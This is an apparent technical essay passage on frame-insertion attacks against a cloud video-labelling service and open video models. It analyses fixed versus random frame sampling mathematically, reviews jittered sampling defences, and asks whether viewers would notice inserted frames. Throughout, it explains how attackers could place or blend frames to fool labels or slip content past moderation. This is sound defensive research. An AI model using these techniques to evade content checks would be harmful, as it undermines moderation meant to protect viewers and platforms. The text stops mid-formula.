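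Giving models a way to decline doesn't necessarily help. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) describes a test in which video language models could answer that they couldn't tell from the video. InternVL2 gave this answer to 3.1 per cent of 129 questions, Qwen to 11.6 per cent, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video to none.

*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) attributes part of the problem to models that treat all frames as equally reliable, and proposes choosing frames by picture quality and relevance to the question. A sharp inserted picture of a car would pass the quality check, and a labelling service has no question to judge relevance against.

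### Whether a score can serve as an alarm

Video-level scores cannot reveal the insertion when inserted frames fill every position the service samples. The service then analyses the same images as it would in a video showing only the car, so it should return nearly the same scores for both. An alarm for low scores would miss the altered video, and an alarm for high scores would also flag genuine car videos.

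Adjusting the scores afterwards would not help. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that this cannot create a signal that the outputs do not contain.

When foreign frames fill only half of the sampled positions, the scores may change slightly, as when the laptop scored 91 per cent instead of 98. But a user would need to know what the picture scores by itself to notice this, and the car and food scores did not change at all. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 might be more useful, because it would restore any animal labels that scored between 0.1 and 0.3, although it would also add more wrong labels to ordinary videos.

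### What time-stamped labels add

According to Google Cloud's documentation, each frame label has its own time and score. With one foreign frame every two seconds, the frame labels should alternate between the car and the animals, even if the video labels include only the car. This alternation would be a much clearer sign of inserted frames than any single score. Hosseini and colleagues published no frame labels, so this prediction is based on the sampling rule they found.

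Wang and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between the overall result and the results for individual frames in a recording of speech and bicycle noise. Their attention-pooling system gave some frames high scores for a bus but gave those frames little weight, so it correctly found no bus in the recording as a whole. Here the frame scores were wrong, whereas in an altered video the frame labels for animals would be right.

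Many users may never see this information, because the service returns shot labels without frame labels unless the customer requests both, as Google Cloud recommends. Frame labels also don't help when inserted frames fill every sampled position, because all the frame labels then describe the car and agree with the video labels.

Shot labels may still give a clue in that case. In the building test, the service returned 60 one-second shots, all with car labels. It is unusual for a video to cut every second and stay on the same subject, and a user could notice this by comparing the shot times with the labels. However, a fast-cut car advertisement might look similar, so the pattern would be a reason to watch the video, not proof that someone had altered it.

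## Fixed and random sampling compared by probability

Under fixed sampling, what a service reads depends on where the foreign frames are, and their number matters much less. Let *r* be the frame rate, *K* the number of foreign frames in each second of video and *L* the number of frames the service samples from each second. The insertion rate is *K/r*. If *K* is no larger than *L* and every foreign frame occupies a sampled position, the sampled share is *K/L*. This exceeds the insertion rate by a factor of

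$$\frac{K/L}{K/r} = \frac{r}{L}$$

At 25 fps with one sample per second, the factor is 25, so at an insertion rate of 4 per cent, all the sampled frames are inserted ones.

Random sampling removes this factor. If the service draws its *L* frames afresh from each second, with every frame equally likely, each sampled frame has a *K/r* chance of being foreign, wherever the foreign frames are, and the foreign share of the sample again averages 4 per cent. To fill half of the sample with foreign frames, an attacker would have to replace about half of the video, which would then no longer look like the original. Hosseini and colleagues proposed this countermeasure in their paper on the April tests, keeping the rate at one frame per second, and worked out the main probabilities in an appendix.

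### The chance of sampling a foreign frame

Within one second, the first sampled frame is original with probability (*r* − *K*)/*r*. If it is, one original frame fewer remains, so the second is original with probability (*r* − *K* − 1)/(*r* − 1), and so on. The chance of drawing at least one foreign frame is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} \frac{r-K-(i-1)}{r-(i-1)}$$

With two foreign frames and two samples per second at 25 fps, this is 1 − (23/25 × 22/24), or 15.7 per cent.

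The expected number of foreign frames in the sample is *KL/r*, which is 0.16 in the same example. Hosseini and colleagues give this as an approximation for small *K* and *L*, but it is exact. Each of the *L* sampled frames is foreign with probability *K/r*, and expected values add up even when the draws affect one another. (The appendix also has a step-by-step formula for this number, which seems to lack a term, since for a single draw it gives zero instead of *K/r*.)

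For a one-minute video at 25 fps, with one foreign frame and one sample per second, the draws in different seconds are independent, so

$$P(\text{at least one in 60}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{60} \approx 0.914 \qquad E = 60 \times \tfrac{1}{25} = 2.4$$

The service has a 91 per cent chance of reading at least one inserted frame, but it will usually read only two or three out of 60. The chance of reading six or more is about 3 per cent. In March 2017, inserted frames were enough to replace the labels when they made up half of the frames read, but the chance of reading 30 or more here is below one in 10²⁵.

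Random sampling thus reduces the share of foreign frames without excluding them, so the labels are safe only if the next step gives little weight to a small minority of frames. Averaging the frame scores would do this, giving "Audi" a score of only about 0.04 from an expected 2.4 car frames, but taking the maximum would not.

Dilution is also less reliable in short videos. A two-second clip has only two sampled frames, and the chance that at least one of them is foreign is 7.8 per cent. Someone who could keep submitting the clip would therefore fill at least half of the sample about once in 13 attempts, on average. Sampling more frames at random makes it less likely that foreign frames will fill so much of the sample, but it doesn't lower their average share. With ten random frames per second, the chance of sampling the foreign frame in any given second rises from 4 to 40 per cent, but foreign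 frames still make up 4 per cent of the sample on average.

### The effect of frame rate

The next table assumes one foreign frame and one sampled frame per second. Under fixed sampling, the foreign frame is at the sampled position.

| Frame rate | Duration of one frame | Sampled share, fixed | Expected sampled share, random | Expected foreign frames among 60, random | Chance of at least one among 60, random |
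|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fps | 41.7 ms | 100% | 4.2% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 25 fps | 40 ms | 100% | 4% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 30 fps | 33.3 ms | 100% | 3.3% | 2 | 87% |
| 50 fps | 20 ms | 100% | 2% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 60 fps | 16.7 ms | 100% | 1.7% | 1 | 64% |

A higher frame rate weakens fixed sampling. At 60 fps, an attacker can control all of the labels by changing one frame in 60, and each changed frame is on screen for less than half as long as at 25 fps. Under random sampling, a higher frame rate helps the service, because a single inserted frame is a smaller share of the video and so is less likely to be sampled.

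### The 2017 test

Hosseini and colleagues could not make Google's service sample at random, so they tested the idea indirectly by inserting two pictures per second at random positions in the video, which left the labels mostly unchanged.

They argue that a random attacker facing a fixed sampler is equivalent to a fixed attacker facing a random sampler. This is correct for the number of foreign frames in the sample. In both cases, the frame sampled in each second has a 2/25 (8 per cent) chance of being foreign, independently of the other seconds. The sample from a one-minute video would contain 4.8 foreign frames on average, with only a 0.7 per cent chance of containing none. Unless the videos were very short, the service almost certainly read some foreign frames and still returned no labels for them. This makes the test more informative than if the sampler had missed every insertion.

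The equivalence does not extend to the original frames. In the test, the service still read them at even intervals, from the start of each second. A random sampler would read them at uneven intervals, which could matter to a model that takes frames in order. The researchers concluded that the service could adopt random sampling "without losing the performance", but they did not test that part of the claim. They also don't report how many videos they used or give a figure for "mostly the same" labels.

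The result also applies only to the way the service combined its frames in April 2017. The service ignored a picture that filled about 8 per cent of the sample, but when the picture filled half, all the labels returned were for the picture. A service that gave more weight to rare but confident detections could fail even when the picture filled only 8 per cent of the sample.

### Randomness with bounded gaps

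The simplest way to randomise a sampler is to choose a starting position at random and then read every 25th frame from there. If the foreign frames are also 25 frames apart, their expected share of the sample is still 4 per cent, but there is a 96 per cent chance that the service reads none of them and a 4 per cent chance that it reads nothing else. Someone who can resubmit the video will need 25 attempts on average to succeed.

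Li and Wang (2020) reject this method for that reason in *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities*. Hanhan Li worked at Google AI, and the paper directly addresses the 2017 attack, although it refers only to "a popular cloud video API". It describes in the past tense what "the original service" did, without stating whether the company had since changed the service.

Their own method, jittering with reflection, divides the video into equal intervals and takes one frame from each. It chooses the first position at random, then finds each later one by moving forward one interval, plus or minus a small random jitter. If the new position falls outside the next interval, the method reflects it back inside. Suppose an interval is 25 frames, the jitter is at most three frames and the first sample is frame 23, counting from zero. A jitter of +3 would put the next sample at frame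 51, but the second interval ends at frame 49, so the method reflects the position back to frame 48.

Li and Wang prove that random sampling gives every frame in the video the same chance of selection, here 1 in 25, and that the gap between neighbouring samples differs from the interval by no more than the largest jitter. They also prove that the chance of missing every member of a recurring set of frames falls exponentially as the set grows. This result applies to the original frames, which the service missed under fixed sampling, as well as to the inserted ones. It therefore practically rules out a sample made up entirely of inserted frames in any video of reasonable length, while the equal chance of selection keeps their average share of the sample at 4 per cent.

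Small jitters weaken this protection in short videos. If each jitter is at most one frame, the position within the interval typically drifts by only about six frames over a minute, so a sampler that starts near the inserted frames may hit them several times. Drawing each position independently avoids this, but the gaps between samples then range from one frame to 49. Even spacing matters for software that infers motion or depth from neighbouring samples, or that matches the pictures to a soundtrack. Li and Wang leave this trade-off to the provider.

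Li and Wang tested how jitter affects the accuracy of ordinary labelling on the 2018 version of the YouTube-8M collection, which has about six million videos. They took frames five seconds apart, grouped them in pairs and sampled one frame from each pair, so that any effect of the jitter would be easy to see. Accuracy fell slightly as the jitter increased. This result supplies some of the evidence missing from the 2017 test, but they inserted no foreign frames, so their claim of protection rests on their proof.

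*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a related defence that keeps the number of frames the same but replaces short runs of frames with runs that start at a random point nearby. For example, the 10th frame of the new video may come from anywhere between the 6th and the 14th of the old one. The method defends against small computed changes to pixels, which stop working when the order of the frames changes. An inserted picture of a car doesn't depend on order, so shuffling would help against it only by moving it away from a position that a fixed sampler reads.

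### Short segments and omission

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a service misses a short segment completely. Let the segment last *d* seconds in a video of *T* seconds, and let the service read *N* frames, so that even spacing gives a gap of *s* = *T/N*. If the segment could be anywhere, and ignoring small effects at the ends of the video, the chances of missing it are

$$P_{\text{fixed}} = 1 - \frac{d}{s} \qquad P_{\text{independent}} = \left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)^{N} \qquad P_{\text{interval}} = 1 - \frac{d}{s} + \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^{3}$$

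The first formula is for evenly spaced frames, the second for *N* independent draws from the whole video, and the third for one random draw from each interval. The first and third hold for segments no longer than *s*, and evenly spaced frames never miss a segment longer than that.

All three methods place the same average number of samples in the segment, *d/s*. They differ because random draws sometimes put two or more samples in the same segment, which leaves fewer for elsewhere. Statisticians call one draw per interval stratified random sampling. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), a study of video language models that agree too readily with their users, used it in a baseline to keep randomly chosen frames from clustering. It drew one frame each from the beginning, middle and end of every video.

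The table below applies the formulas to a video of 128 seconds with 16 sampled frames, eight seconds apart. In the "aimed" columns, someone who knows the sampling method has put the segment where the service is most likely to miss it. The position makes no difference for independent draws.

| Length of segment | Fixed | Fixed, aimed | Independent draws | One draw per interval | One draw per interval, aimed |
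|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 75% | 100% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 100% | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| 6 seconds | 25% | 100% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| 12 seconds | 0% | 0% | 21% | 2% | 6% |

Fixed spacing is the best of the three methods for footage that nobody has tampered with, but the worst for segments shorter than the gap when someone knows the sampling positions. Drawing one frame at random from each interval is only slightly worse than fixed spacing on untampered footage, and much better at catching those short segments when someone knows the fixed positions. Independent draws are a poor choice for finding short events because they can miss a 12-second segment about one time in five.

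Cao and colleagues simulated fixed spacing and got similar results. They inserted segments that took up 1 to 10 per cent of a 2,000-frame video, sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. With 16 frames, a segment shorter than 6 per cent of the video never appeared in more than one sampled frame. They also write that the chance of missing a segment entirely grows exponentially with the length of the video, but the formula does not support this. With 16 frames, the chance of missing a four-second segment is 50 per cent in a video of 128 seconds, 75 per cent in one twice as long and 98 per cent in an hour-long one. The chance of catching it is inversely proportional to the video's length, so it falls much more slowly than it would exponentially.

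Even when random sampling catches a short segment, the segment may not affect the video's labels because it makes up only a small share of the sampled frames. A harmful clip that takes up 4 per cent of a video makes up about 4 per cent of a random sample, the same share as one foreign frame per second at 25 fps. A labelling rule that ignores the inserted car may therefore ignore the harmful clip too. Random sampling protects labels that describe the whole video, but a moderation system looking for brief content would need a different rule for combining frames.

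### What randomness costs

In 2017, Google's service returned identical labels and scores each time it was given the same file. If a service sampled frames at random on each run, a label scoring close to the cut-off could appear in one run and disappear in the next, which would make errors harder to reproduce and decisions harder to check. A provider could avoid this by calculating the sampling positions from the file's contents and a secret key. The same file would then always get the same labels, while any altered version would get new sampling positions.

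Hosseini and colleagues also recommend random sampling for shot detection, where it has further drawbacks. Sampling one frame per second would miss short shots, so they suggest about ten, with a higher threshold for marking a cut because frames further apart differ more, even within a shot. They also suggest running the detector several times and averaging the results. This method can't locate each cut exactly, but they consider an estimate to within a second good enough for most uses.

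### Reading more frames

Reading more frames makes the attack harder even if the positions stay fixed, because it reduces the factor *r/L*. If a service reads five frames per second of a 25 fps video, an attacker must replace all five, or 20 per cent of the video, to control the whole sample. Inserting one frame per second fills at most a fifth of the sample. If the service reads every frame, the share of inserted frames in the sample equals the insertion rate, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing where to insert them.

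Most of the computation is in the image classifier. Li and Wang cite 7.6 billion multiply-and-add operations for ResNet101, a common image network, to process one small frame. At that rate, a minute of 25 fps video takes 456 billion operations if one frame per second is classified and 11.4 trillion if every frame is.

Extra frames also bring diminishing gains for video language models. *ProbFaS* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, with evenly spaced frames. On Video-MME, a set of 2,700 questions about 900 videos, accuracy rose from 56.3 per cent with 8 frames to 64.4 with 32 and 69.1 with 128. The first fourfold increase in frames added about eight points, and the second added fewer than five.

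Beyond some point, sampling more frames can lower accuracy. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) found that accuracy with evenly spaced frames peaked at around 62 per cent with 256 frames and was slightly lower with 600. In *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* (2025), many models lost accuracy between 128 and 256 frames, and denser sampling often produced more input than a model could accept. All three studies used ordinary videos, so they measure how extra frames affect accuracy and computation but not how well they protect against inserted frames.

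### Choosing frames by content

A sampler can also choose frames based on the video's content. Fojcik and Syga (2025), in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, tested this on software that checks whether an upload copies a known video. The winning system in a 2023 competition run by Meta read one frame from each second of video. When Fojcik and Syga blacked out the middle frame of every second, the system's matching score fell by more than 60 per cent.

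They tried two replacements, both based on how much each frame differs from the one before. The first picked the frames where the difference peaked. It scored 0.930 on the competition's altered videos and 0.371 after the blackouts, presumably because a black frame creates a sharp peak, which the sampler then picks. The second picked frames halfway between the peaks, and its score fell only to 0.884. Blacking out each frame at random with a 1 in 25 chance had about the same effect (0.881).

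In this test, the second method removed the special weakness at fixed positions and needed fewer than one frame per second. But Fojcik and Syga aimed their blackouts at a sampler that reads the middle of each second. The second method is still deterministic, so someone who aimed at it could calculate its choices and try to place frames there.

Their work also qualifies the figure of *K/r*. Because an encoder stores many frames as changes from their neighbours, blacking out one frame alters several frames after decoding. A random sampler may therefore read a somewhat larger share of affected frames. In the 2017 position test, however, this spread was too weak to produce any car label when the car was next to a sampled frame.

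Cao and colleagues suggest using a separate image model to check randomly selected frames for harmful content, but they did not test this and expect the computation to limit its use. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, point out that no defence applied after sampling can restore a frame that the sampler never read. They call for future work on "sampling-aware coverage guarantees", which would ensure that the sample represents every safety-relevant segment.

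Li and Wang's bounded gaps already provide a limited guarantee of this kind. With an interval of 25 frames and a jitter of at most three, neighbouring samples are never more than 28 frames apart, so any segment of at least 28 frames (1.12 seconds at 25 fps) contains at least one sample. This guarantees only that the service reads the segment, and later processing could still suppress it.

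## Experiments on whether people notice a single frame

A labelling service skips most of a video's frames, but a player shows all of them. Hosseini and colleagues tested no viewers, so they base their claim that the change is "hardly noticeable" on the low insertion rate and the speed of human vision. In the April paper, they write that people need about 50 milliseconds to process and comprehend a picture, and conclude that viewers cannot distinctly understand single frames in videos faster than 20 fps.

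"Hardly noticeable" could mean several things. One viewer might see a flash but be unable to tell what it showed. Another might recognise a car every second and find it irritating, but still follow the wildlife film easily. The April argument is only about whether viewers recognise the inserted picture, and the researchers' formal limit on the attack requires only that people can still perceive the original content. Neither addresses whether viewers notice a flash, which is what would most likely make them suspicious.

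### Visual masking

Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, point out that people can easily see a picture that lasts 20 milliseconds if a blank screen follows it. If another picture follows in the same place, the first becomes much harder to see, an effect psychologists call visual masking. Pictures shown just before the brief one can also make it harder to see.

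A later picture, called a mask, can hide an earlier one. A common explanation is that the brain continues to process a picture after it has left the screen, and the mask interrupts this processing. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) supports this explanation with recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. One of the brain's responses began at a fixed time after a brief picture appeared and stopped at a fixed time after the mask appeared.

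The important interval is therefore the time from the start of one picture to the start of the next. In a video, each frame follows the last without a gap, so this interval equals the duration of a frame, which is 40 milliseconds at 25 fps and 16.7 milliseconds at 60 fps.

### Where the 50 milliseconds come from

Hosseini and colleagues took their figure of 50 milliseconds from the study by Del Cul and colleagues, who tested 12 people. On most trials, a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 milliseconds slightly away from the centre of the screen. Four letters then appeared around the same spot for 250 milliseconds to mask it. The researchers varied the interval between the start of the digit and the start of the letters from 16 to 100 milliseconds. After each trial, the participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary, and then rated how visible it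 had been. Some trials had no digit, which let the researchers check for false reports.

The participants rated a digit as visible on 97.4 per cent of trials with an interval of 100 milliseconds, but on only 0.3 per cent of trials without a digit. The results changed abruptly between 33 milliseconds, when the digit was mostly unseen, and 66, when it was mostly seen. Del Cul and colleagues defined the threshold as the interval at which the results changed most steeply. It averaged 43.9 milliseconds for the visibility ratings and 40.8 for the judgements about the number.

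The digit lasted only 16 milliseconds on every trial, including those where almost everyone saw it. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to miss a digit if a mask follows within about 40 to 45 milliseconds, not that they need to look at a picture for 50 milliseconds to understand it. This distinction matters less for a foreign frame, because the next frame always follows at once, but the exact threshold does matter. A 40-millisecond frame would be below the limit of what viewers can see if the threshold were 50 milliseconds, but the measured averages put it almost exactly at the limit.

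The visibility thresholds also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 10.5 milliseconds. If they followed a bell curve, about 36 per cent of people would have a threshold below 40 milliseconds, the length of a frame at 25 fps, and under 1 per cent would have one below 16.7 milliseconds, the length of a frame at 60 fps. The participants' judgements about the number were also no better than chance at an interval of 16 milliseconds. The experiment thus supports the researchers' argument at 60 fps, but not at 25 fps, the frame rate of most of their own test files.

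At intervals of 50 and 66 milliseconds, some participants judged the digit better than chance even on trials where they rated it as unseen. A viewer who reports seeing nothing unusual may therefore still have been affected by the foreign frame.

The digit was small and off-centre, whereas an inserted photograph fills the whole frame and a viewer looks straight at the video. The letters also surrounded the digit without overlapping it. However, the participants knew that a digit was likely to appear and were trying to see it. These differences work in opposite directions, so the threshold for a foreign frame could be higher or lower than 44 milliseconds.

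### Pictures shown for 13 milliseconds

The experiments by Potter and colleagues used photographs, which makes them more relevant to a foreign frame. Hosseini and colleagues cite them in the April paper, but only to support the general point that the speed of vision depends on the contrast between successive pictures. They don't mention the experiments' main result, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 50 milliseconds.

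In the first experiment, 32 people watched rapid sequences of six unrelated colour photographs, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds with no gap before the next. The target was a photograph described in a few words, such as "swan", "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish". Half of the participants read the description just before the sequence and half just afterwards. They then answered whether the target had appeared, which it had in three quarters of the sequences. The target was never the first or last photograph, so it was always masked by the photographs before and after it. None of the participants had seen the photographs before.

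The participants did better than chance at every duration, including 13 milliseconds, even when they learned the target only afterwards. A second experiment, with 32 new participants and sequences of 12 photographs, gave the same overall result. Accuracy improved steadily with duration, with no sudden drop below 50 milliseconds.

Performance can be better than chance and still be far from reliable. Potter and colleagues measured accuracy with *d′*, a score that corrects for a tendency to answer yes regardless of what was shown. A score of zero means a person cannot tell sequences with the target from those without it. For people who knew the target in advance, the published test statistics imply average scores at 13 milliseconds of about 0.7 with six photographs and 0.5 with twelve. If the target were present half the time, a person with no bias towards yes or no would answer correctly about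 64 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively.

Potter and colleagues also tested how much detail people remembered. After each sequence that contained the target, participants saw two photographs that both fitted the description and chose the one they thought had appeared. In the six-photograph experiment, those who had reported the target chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had missed it. A viewer who recognises an inserted car may therefore remember some of its details.

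Other psychologists questioned whether the photographs had masked one another properly. Many photographs contain plain areas such as sky, which do little to disturb the same part of the previous picture, so the brain may keep processing that part for more than 13 milliseconds. In a repeat of the experiment, 16 people again did better than chance at 13 milliseconds when the masks were photographs. When the masks were densely packed coloured lines, another 16 people did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds, but could do the task at 53. Later tests with smaller steps between durations put the minimum duration for a photograph shown among such lines at about 31 milliseconds.

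The line masks show how well people can see a picture under very strong masking, but the frames on either side of an inserted car are ordinary video pictures. These may well contain sky, grass or a blurred background, which would leave parts of the car unmasked. At 53 and 80 milliseconds, though, photographs interfered more than lines did, possibly because they affect a later stage of processing. Loschky (2007) found that people's ability to recognise a scene also depended on how recognisable the mask was.

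The results agree much better at around 40 milliseconds. Loschky and Larson (2010) cite several experiments in which people recognised the general meaning of a scene with high accuracy after masked presentations of 40 to 60 milliseconds. The table compares the results with the duration of one frame at 60 and 25 fps.

| What people had to recognise | Near 16.7 ms (60 fps) | Near 40 ms (25 fps) |
|---|---|---|
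| Digit followed by letters (Del Cul and colleagues) | No better than chance at 16 ms | Close to the threshold of 40.8 to 43.9 ms |
| Photograph among photographs (Potter and colleagues) | Better than chance at 13 ms | Better than chance at 27 and 53 ms |
| Photograph among coloured lines | No better than chance at 13 and 27 ms | Above the minimum of about 31 ms |
| General meaning of a scene (Loschky and Larson) | No figure | High accuracy at 40 to 60 ms |

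An attentive viewer could probably recognise an inserted image of a car at least some of the time at 25 fps. Recognition would be much less likely at 60 fps, and would depend on how well the surrounding frames masked the car. Film runs at 24 fps, so each frame stays on screen slightly longer than at 25 fps.

### A foreign frame among similar frames

In these picture sequences, the whole image changed every few hundredths of a second, so noticing a change did not help the participants, who had to recognise what each picture showed. In a video of a lion in the grass, however, each frame looks much like the one before it. If a car appears for one frame, the entire picture changes and then changes back, and a viewer can notice this without recognising the car. People should therefore find it easier to detect a foreign frame in a calm shot than to pick out a photograph from a rapid sequence.

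Brightness probably has the most effect on whether people notice a foreign frame. For brief flashes, the eye roughly adds up the light it receives over about a tenth of a second. One frame takes up 40 per cent of that time at 25 fps and about 17 per cent at 60 fps. A white plate of pasta in a dark forest scene would therefore produce an obvious flash at 25 fps and a weaker one at 60. An attacker could make the insertion harder to notice by choosing a picture with similar brightness and colours to the scene. A foreign frame right next to a cut would also be harder to notice, since the picture changes there anyway, but an attacker who has to insert frames at the sampled positions may not find a cut near them.

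None of the experiments above measured how often people notice such a flash. In the study by Del Cul and colleagues, the letters appeared suddenly on every trial, so participants could not use a sudden change to tell whether a digit had been shown. The view that most people would notice a flicker at 25 fps is therefore an inference, although it fits the way the pictures change better than the claim that the insertion is hardly noticeable.

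Recognising the picture could be harder in a video than in a rapid sequence. In experiments on priming, people often fail to identify a word that appears for 25 to 60 milliseconds if a second word follows, stays on the screen for longer and requires a response. Potter and colleagues suggest that the second word gets the viewer's attention and is fully processed, which may keep the viewer from becoming aware of the first. In their own experiments, all the pictures were equally brief and any of them could be the target. A video is more like the priming experiments, because at 25 fps with one foreign frame per second, the scene the viewer wants to watch returns for 960 milliseconds after each car.

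### Repetition, expectation and the screen

Hosseini and colleagues used the same picture throughout each video, so a one-minute video with one foreign frame per second gives the viewer 60 chances to notice it. Suppose the chance of noticing any single appearance is *p*, and the appearances are independent. The chance of noticing at least one of *n* is then

$$P(\text{notice at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

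If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of noticing at least one appearance is 95 per cent for 60 appearances and 79 per cent for 30 (one every two seconds). Even if *p* is only 1 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent for 60 appearances. In practice, noticing one appearance is not independent of noticing another, because a viewer who has noticed one will probably watch for the next, and a regular rhythm makes this easier. Still, describing the change as one frame in 50 is misleading, because a small share of inserted frames can add up to many separate flashes over a whole video.

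Repetition may also help people recognise the picture. Potter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which viewers detected target pictures in sequences as fast as 14 milliseconds per picture. Those viewers had seen the target beforehand, and the experimenters reused pictures, which made them familiar. Potter and colleagues avoided this by showing each photograph in a sequence only once. A viewer of the altered wildlife video would also become familiar with the car through repetition.

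Knowing what to look for also helps, but less at the shortest durations. With six photographs, people who read the description in advance did much better at 80 milliseconds than those who read it afterwards, but no better at 13 milliseconds. Potter and colleagues also cite a test in which advance notice improved accuracy for a single photograph shown for 20 milliseconds between two textured masks. A moderator who suspects tampering should therefore find more foreign frames than someone watching for pleasure. The laboratory results are also a limited guide to ordinary viewers, because all the participants knew that brief pictures were coming and had a task to perform.

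When viewers are asked also matters. Potter and colleagues note that people remember little from rapid sequences, even at 100 to 200 milliseconds per picture, so a viewer could recognise the car and forget it by the end of the video. Asking viewers afterwards whether they noticed anything strange would miss some who did, while asking them to press a button during the video would make them watch for something strange.

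A frame does not always stay on the screen for its nominal duration either. A common screen refreshes 60 times a second, or 2.4 times per frame of a 25 fps video, so it shows some frames for two refreshes (33 milliseconds) and others for three (50 milliseconds). Because 25 frames take exactly 60 refreshes, a foreign frame inserted once every second gets the same number of refreshes each time. Depending on where the insertions fall in that cycle, the viewer may see every car for 33 milliseconds or for 50. The threshold in the experiment with digits lay between those two durations.

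At 60 fps, each frame gets one refresh. If a busy computer skips a refresh, the foreign frame may not appear at all or may last twice as long. Even in a laboratory, Potter and colleagues had to discard an average of 22 per cent of the target trials in one group of their first experiment and 10 per cent in the other, because timing errors had affected the target or the pictures next to it. They used a cathode-ray monitor, on which each picture fades almost at once. Many modern flat screens instead hold a picture until the next refresh and take a few milliseconds to change, so one frame can blur slightly into the next.

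Contrast is easier for an attacker to control. A pale, low-contrast picture is harder to see than a sharp one, but blurring may have less effect than expected. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*, a 2023 review of related research, describes an experiment by Hagmann and Potter with sequences of six pictures. People did better than chance below 80 milliseconds with colour, greyscale and blurred pictures. Even at 80 milliseconds, they failed only with pictures reduced to their coarsest detail. Ordinary compression removes much less detail than that, so it is unlikely to hide an inserted car.

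### What the picture-difference measure leaves out

To limit changes to individual frames, Hosseini and colleagues used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the difference from the original grows. If *D* is the square root of the average squared difference between colour values, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{D}$$

The researchers' guide of 20 dB corresponds to a difference of 25.5 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

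Suppose the wildlife frame and the picture of the car differ by 80 levels, which is plausible for two unrelated photographs. Replacing the frame with the car gives a PSNR of about 10 dB, far below the guide. If the two are blended with one quarter of the weight on the car, every difference is a quarter as large, so *D* falls to 20 and the PSNR rises to about 22 dB. The car could have up to 32 per cent of the weight before the PSNR fell below 20 dB.

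| Change | Difference in levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame replaced with the car | 80 | 10.1 dB |
| Blend with 25 per cent of the car | 20 | 22.1 dB |
| Every pixel in one frame made 10 levels brighter | 10 | 28.1 dB |
| One frame in 50 replaced, averaged over all 50 | 11.3 | 27.1 dB |

The last row quantifies the argument from the low insertion rate. Averaging the squared differences over the whole video instead of one frame lets a complete replacement pass the guide easily, although each car is just as visible as before.

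PSNR also ignores how the differences are arranged. A faint car and a scatter of random specks can have the same PSNR, but only the car has a recognisable shape. The 20 dB guideline is for noisy pictures, so a blended frame that meets it could still contain a visible car.

The measure's biggest limitation here is that it doesn't account for the frames before and after. The researchers made a video in which every frame was the same picture of a building, then raised all the pixel values in one frame by 10. Google's service detected a new shot at that frame. The researchers describe the original and brightened pictures as hardly distinguishable, which is fair for two stills side by side, and the PSNR is comfortably high at 28 dB. But on a typical screen, raising a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 138 increases its light output by about 18 per cent. When an otherwise unchanging picture brightens by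 that much for one frame, a viewer may well see it flicker.

Of the alterations the researchers tried, the blended frame is probably the hardest to notice. Blending reduces the car's contrast and any change in overall brightness to a quarter, yet Google's service returned only labels for the car. If a full-contrast car at 25 fps is close to the limit of what people can recognise, a faint one is probably below it. However, the researchers printed the blended frame only as a still, so this too is an inference from other experiments.

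### Following the original video

Viewers could almost certainly follow the original film. At 25 fps with one frame replaced per second, the original still fills 96 per cent of the running time, and each interruption lasts 40 milliseconds. Hosseini and colleagues cite a guideline that people see continuous motion above about 20 different frames per second. Replacing one frame leaves 24 original frames per second, or 23 in a film at 24 fps. The foreign frame interrupts the motion in a way that a missing frame would not, but the next frame shows the animal in nearly the same place as before.

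The attack therefore meets the researchers' formal requirement, that people can still perceive the original content, even if viewers notice every inserted picture. Whether visible flashes matter depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who adds a harmless picture to an illegal video mainly needs the software to be wrong, and the intended audience may tolerate a flicker. But to corrupt a company's video catalogue undetected, the attacker needs the staff who watch the videos to notice nothing. For that purpose, one full-contrast picture every second at 25 fps works poorly, and a faint blend at 60 fps would work much better.

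## Laboratory experiments on open video models

Hosseini and colleagues could only send files to Google's service and read the labels that came back. Researchers who download an open model and run it themselves know which frames it reads, can follow a picture through each layer of the network, and can repeat a test on thousands of videos to measure how often the model fails. They have studied two kinds of failure, in which a few altered frames change a label or the model misses content.

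### Two frames at the end of a clip

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added frames to the end of a video instead of inserting them among its existing frames. Each added frame was an end card, a black picture with words such as "thanks for watching", and the researchers made small computed changes to these cards only. They tested six action-recognition models, which give each clip one label from a fixed list of human actions. They used clips from two public collections, UCF-101 (13,320 videos of 101 actions) and HMDB-51 (6,849 clips of 51 actions). Each model received 28 frames, of which two (about 7 per cent) were altered end cards.

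To compute the changes, the researchers needed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internal values. With it, they could calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error, move every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. If *E* is the change to the end cards, *X̂* the lengthened video, *J* the model and *y* the correct label, the task is

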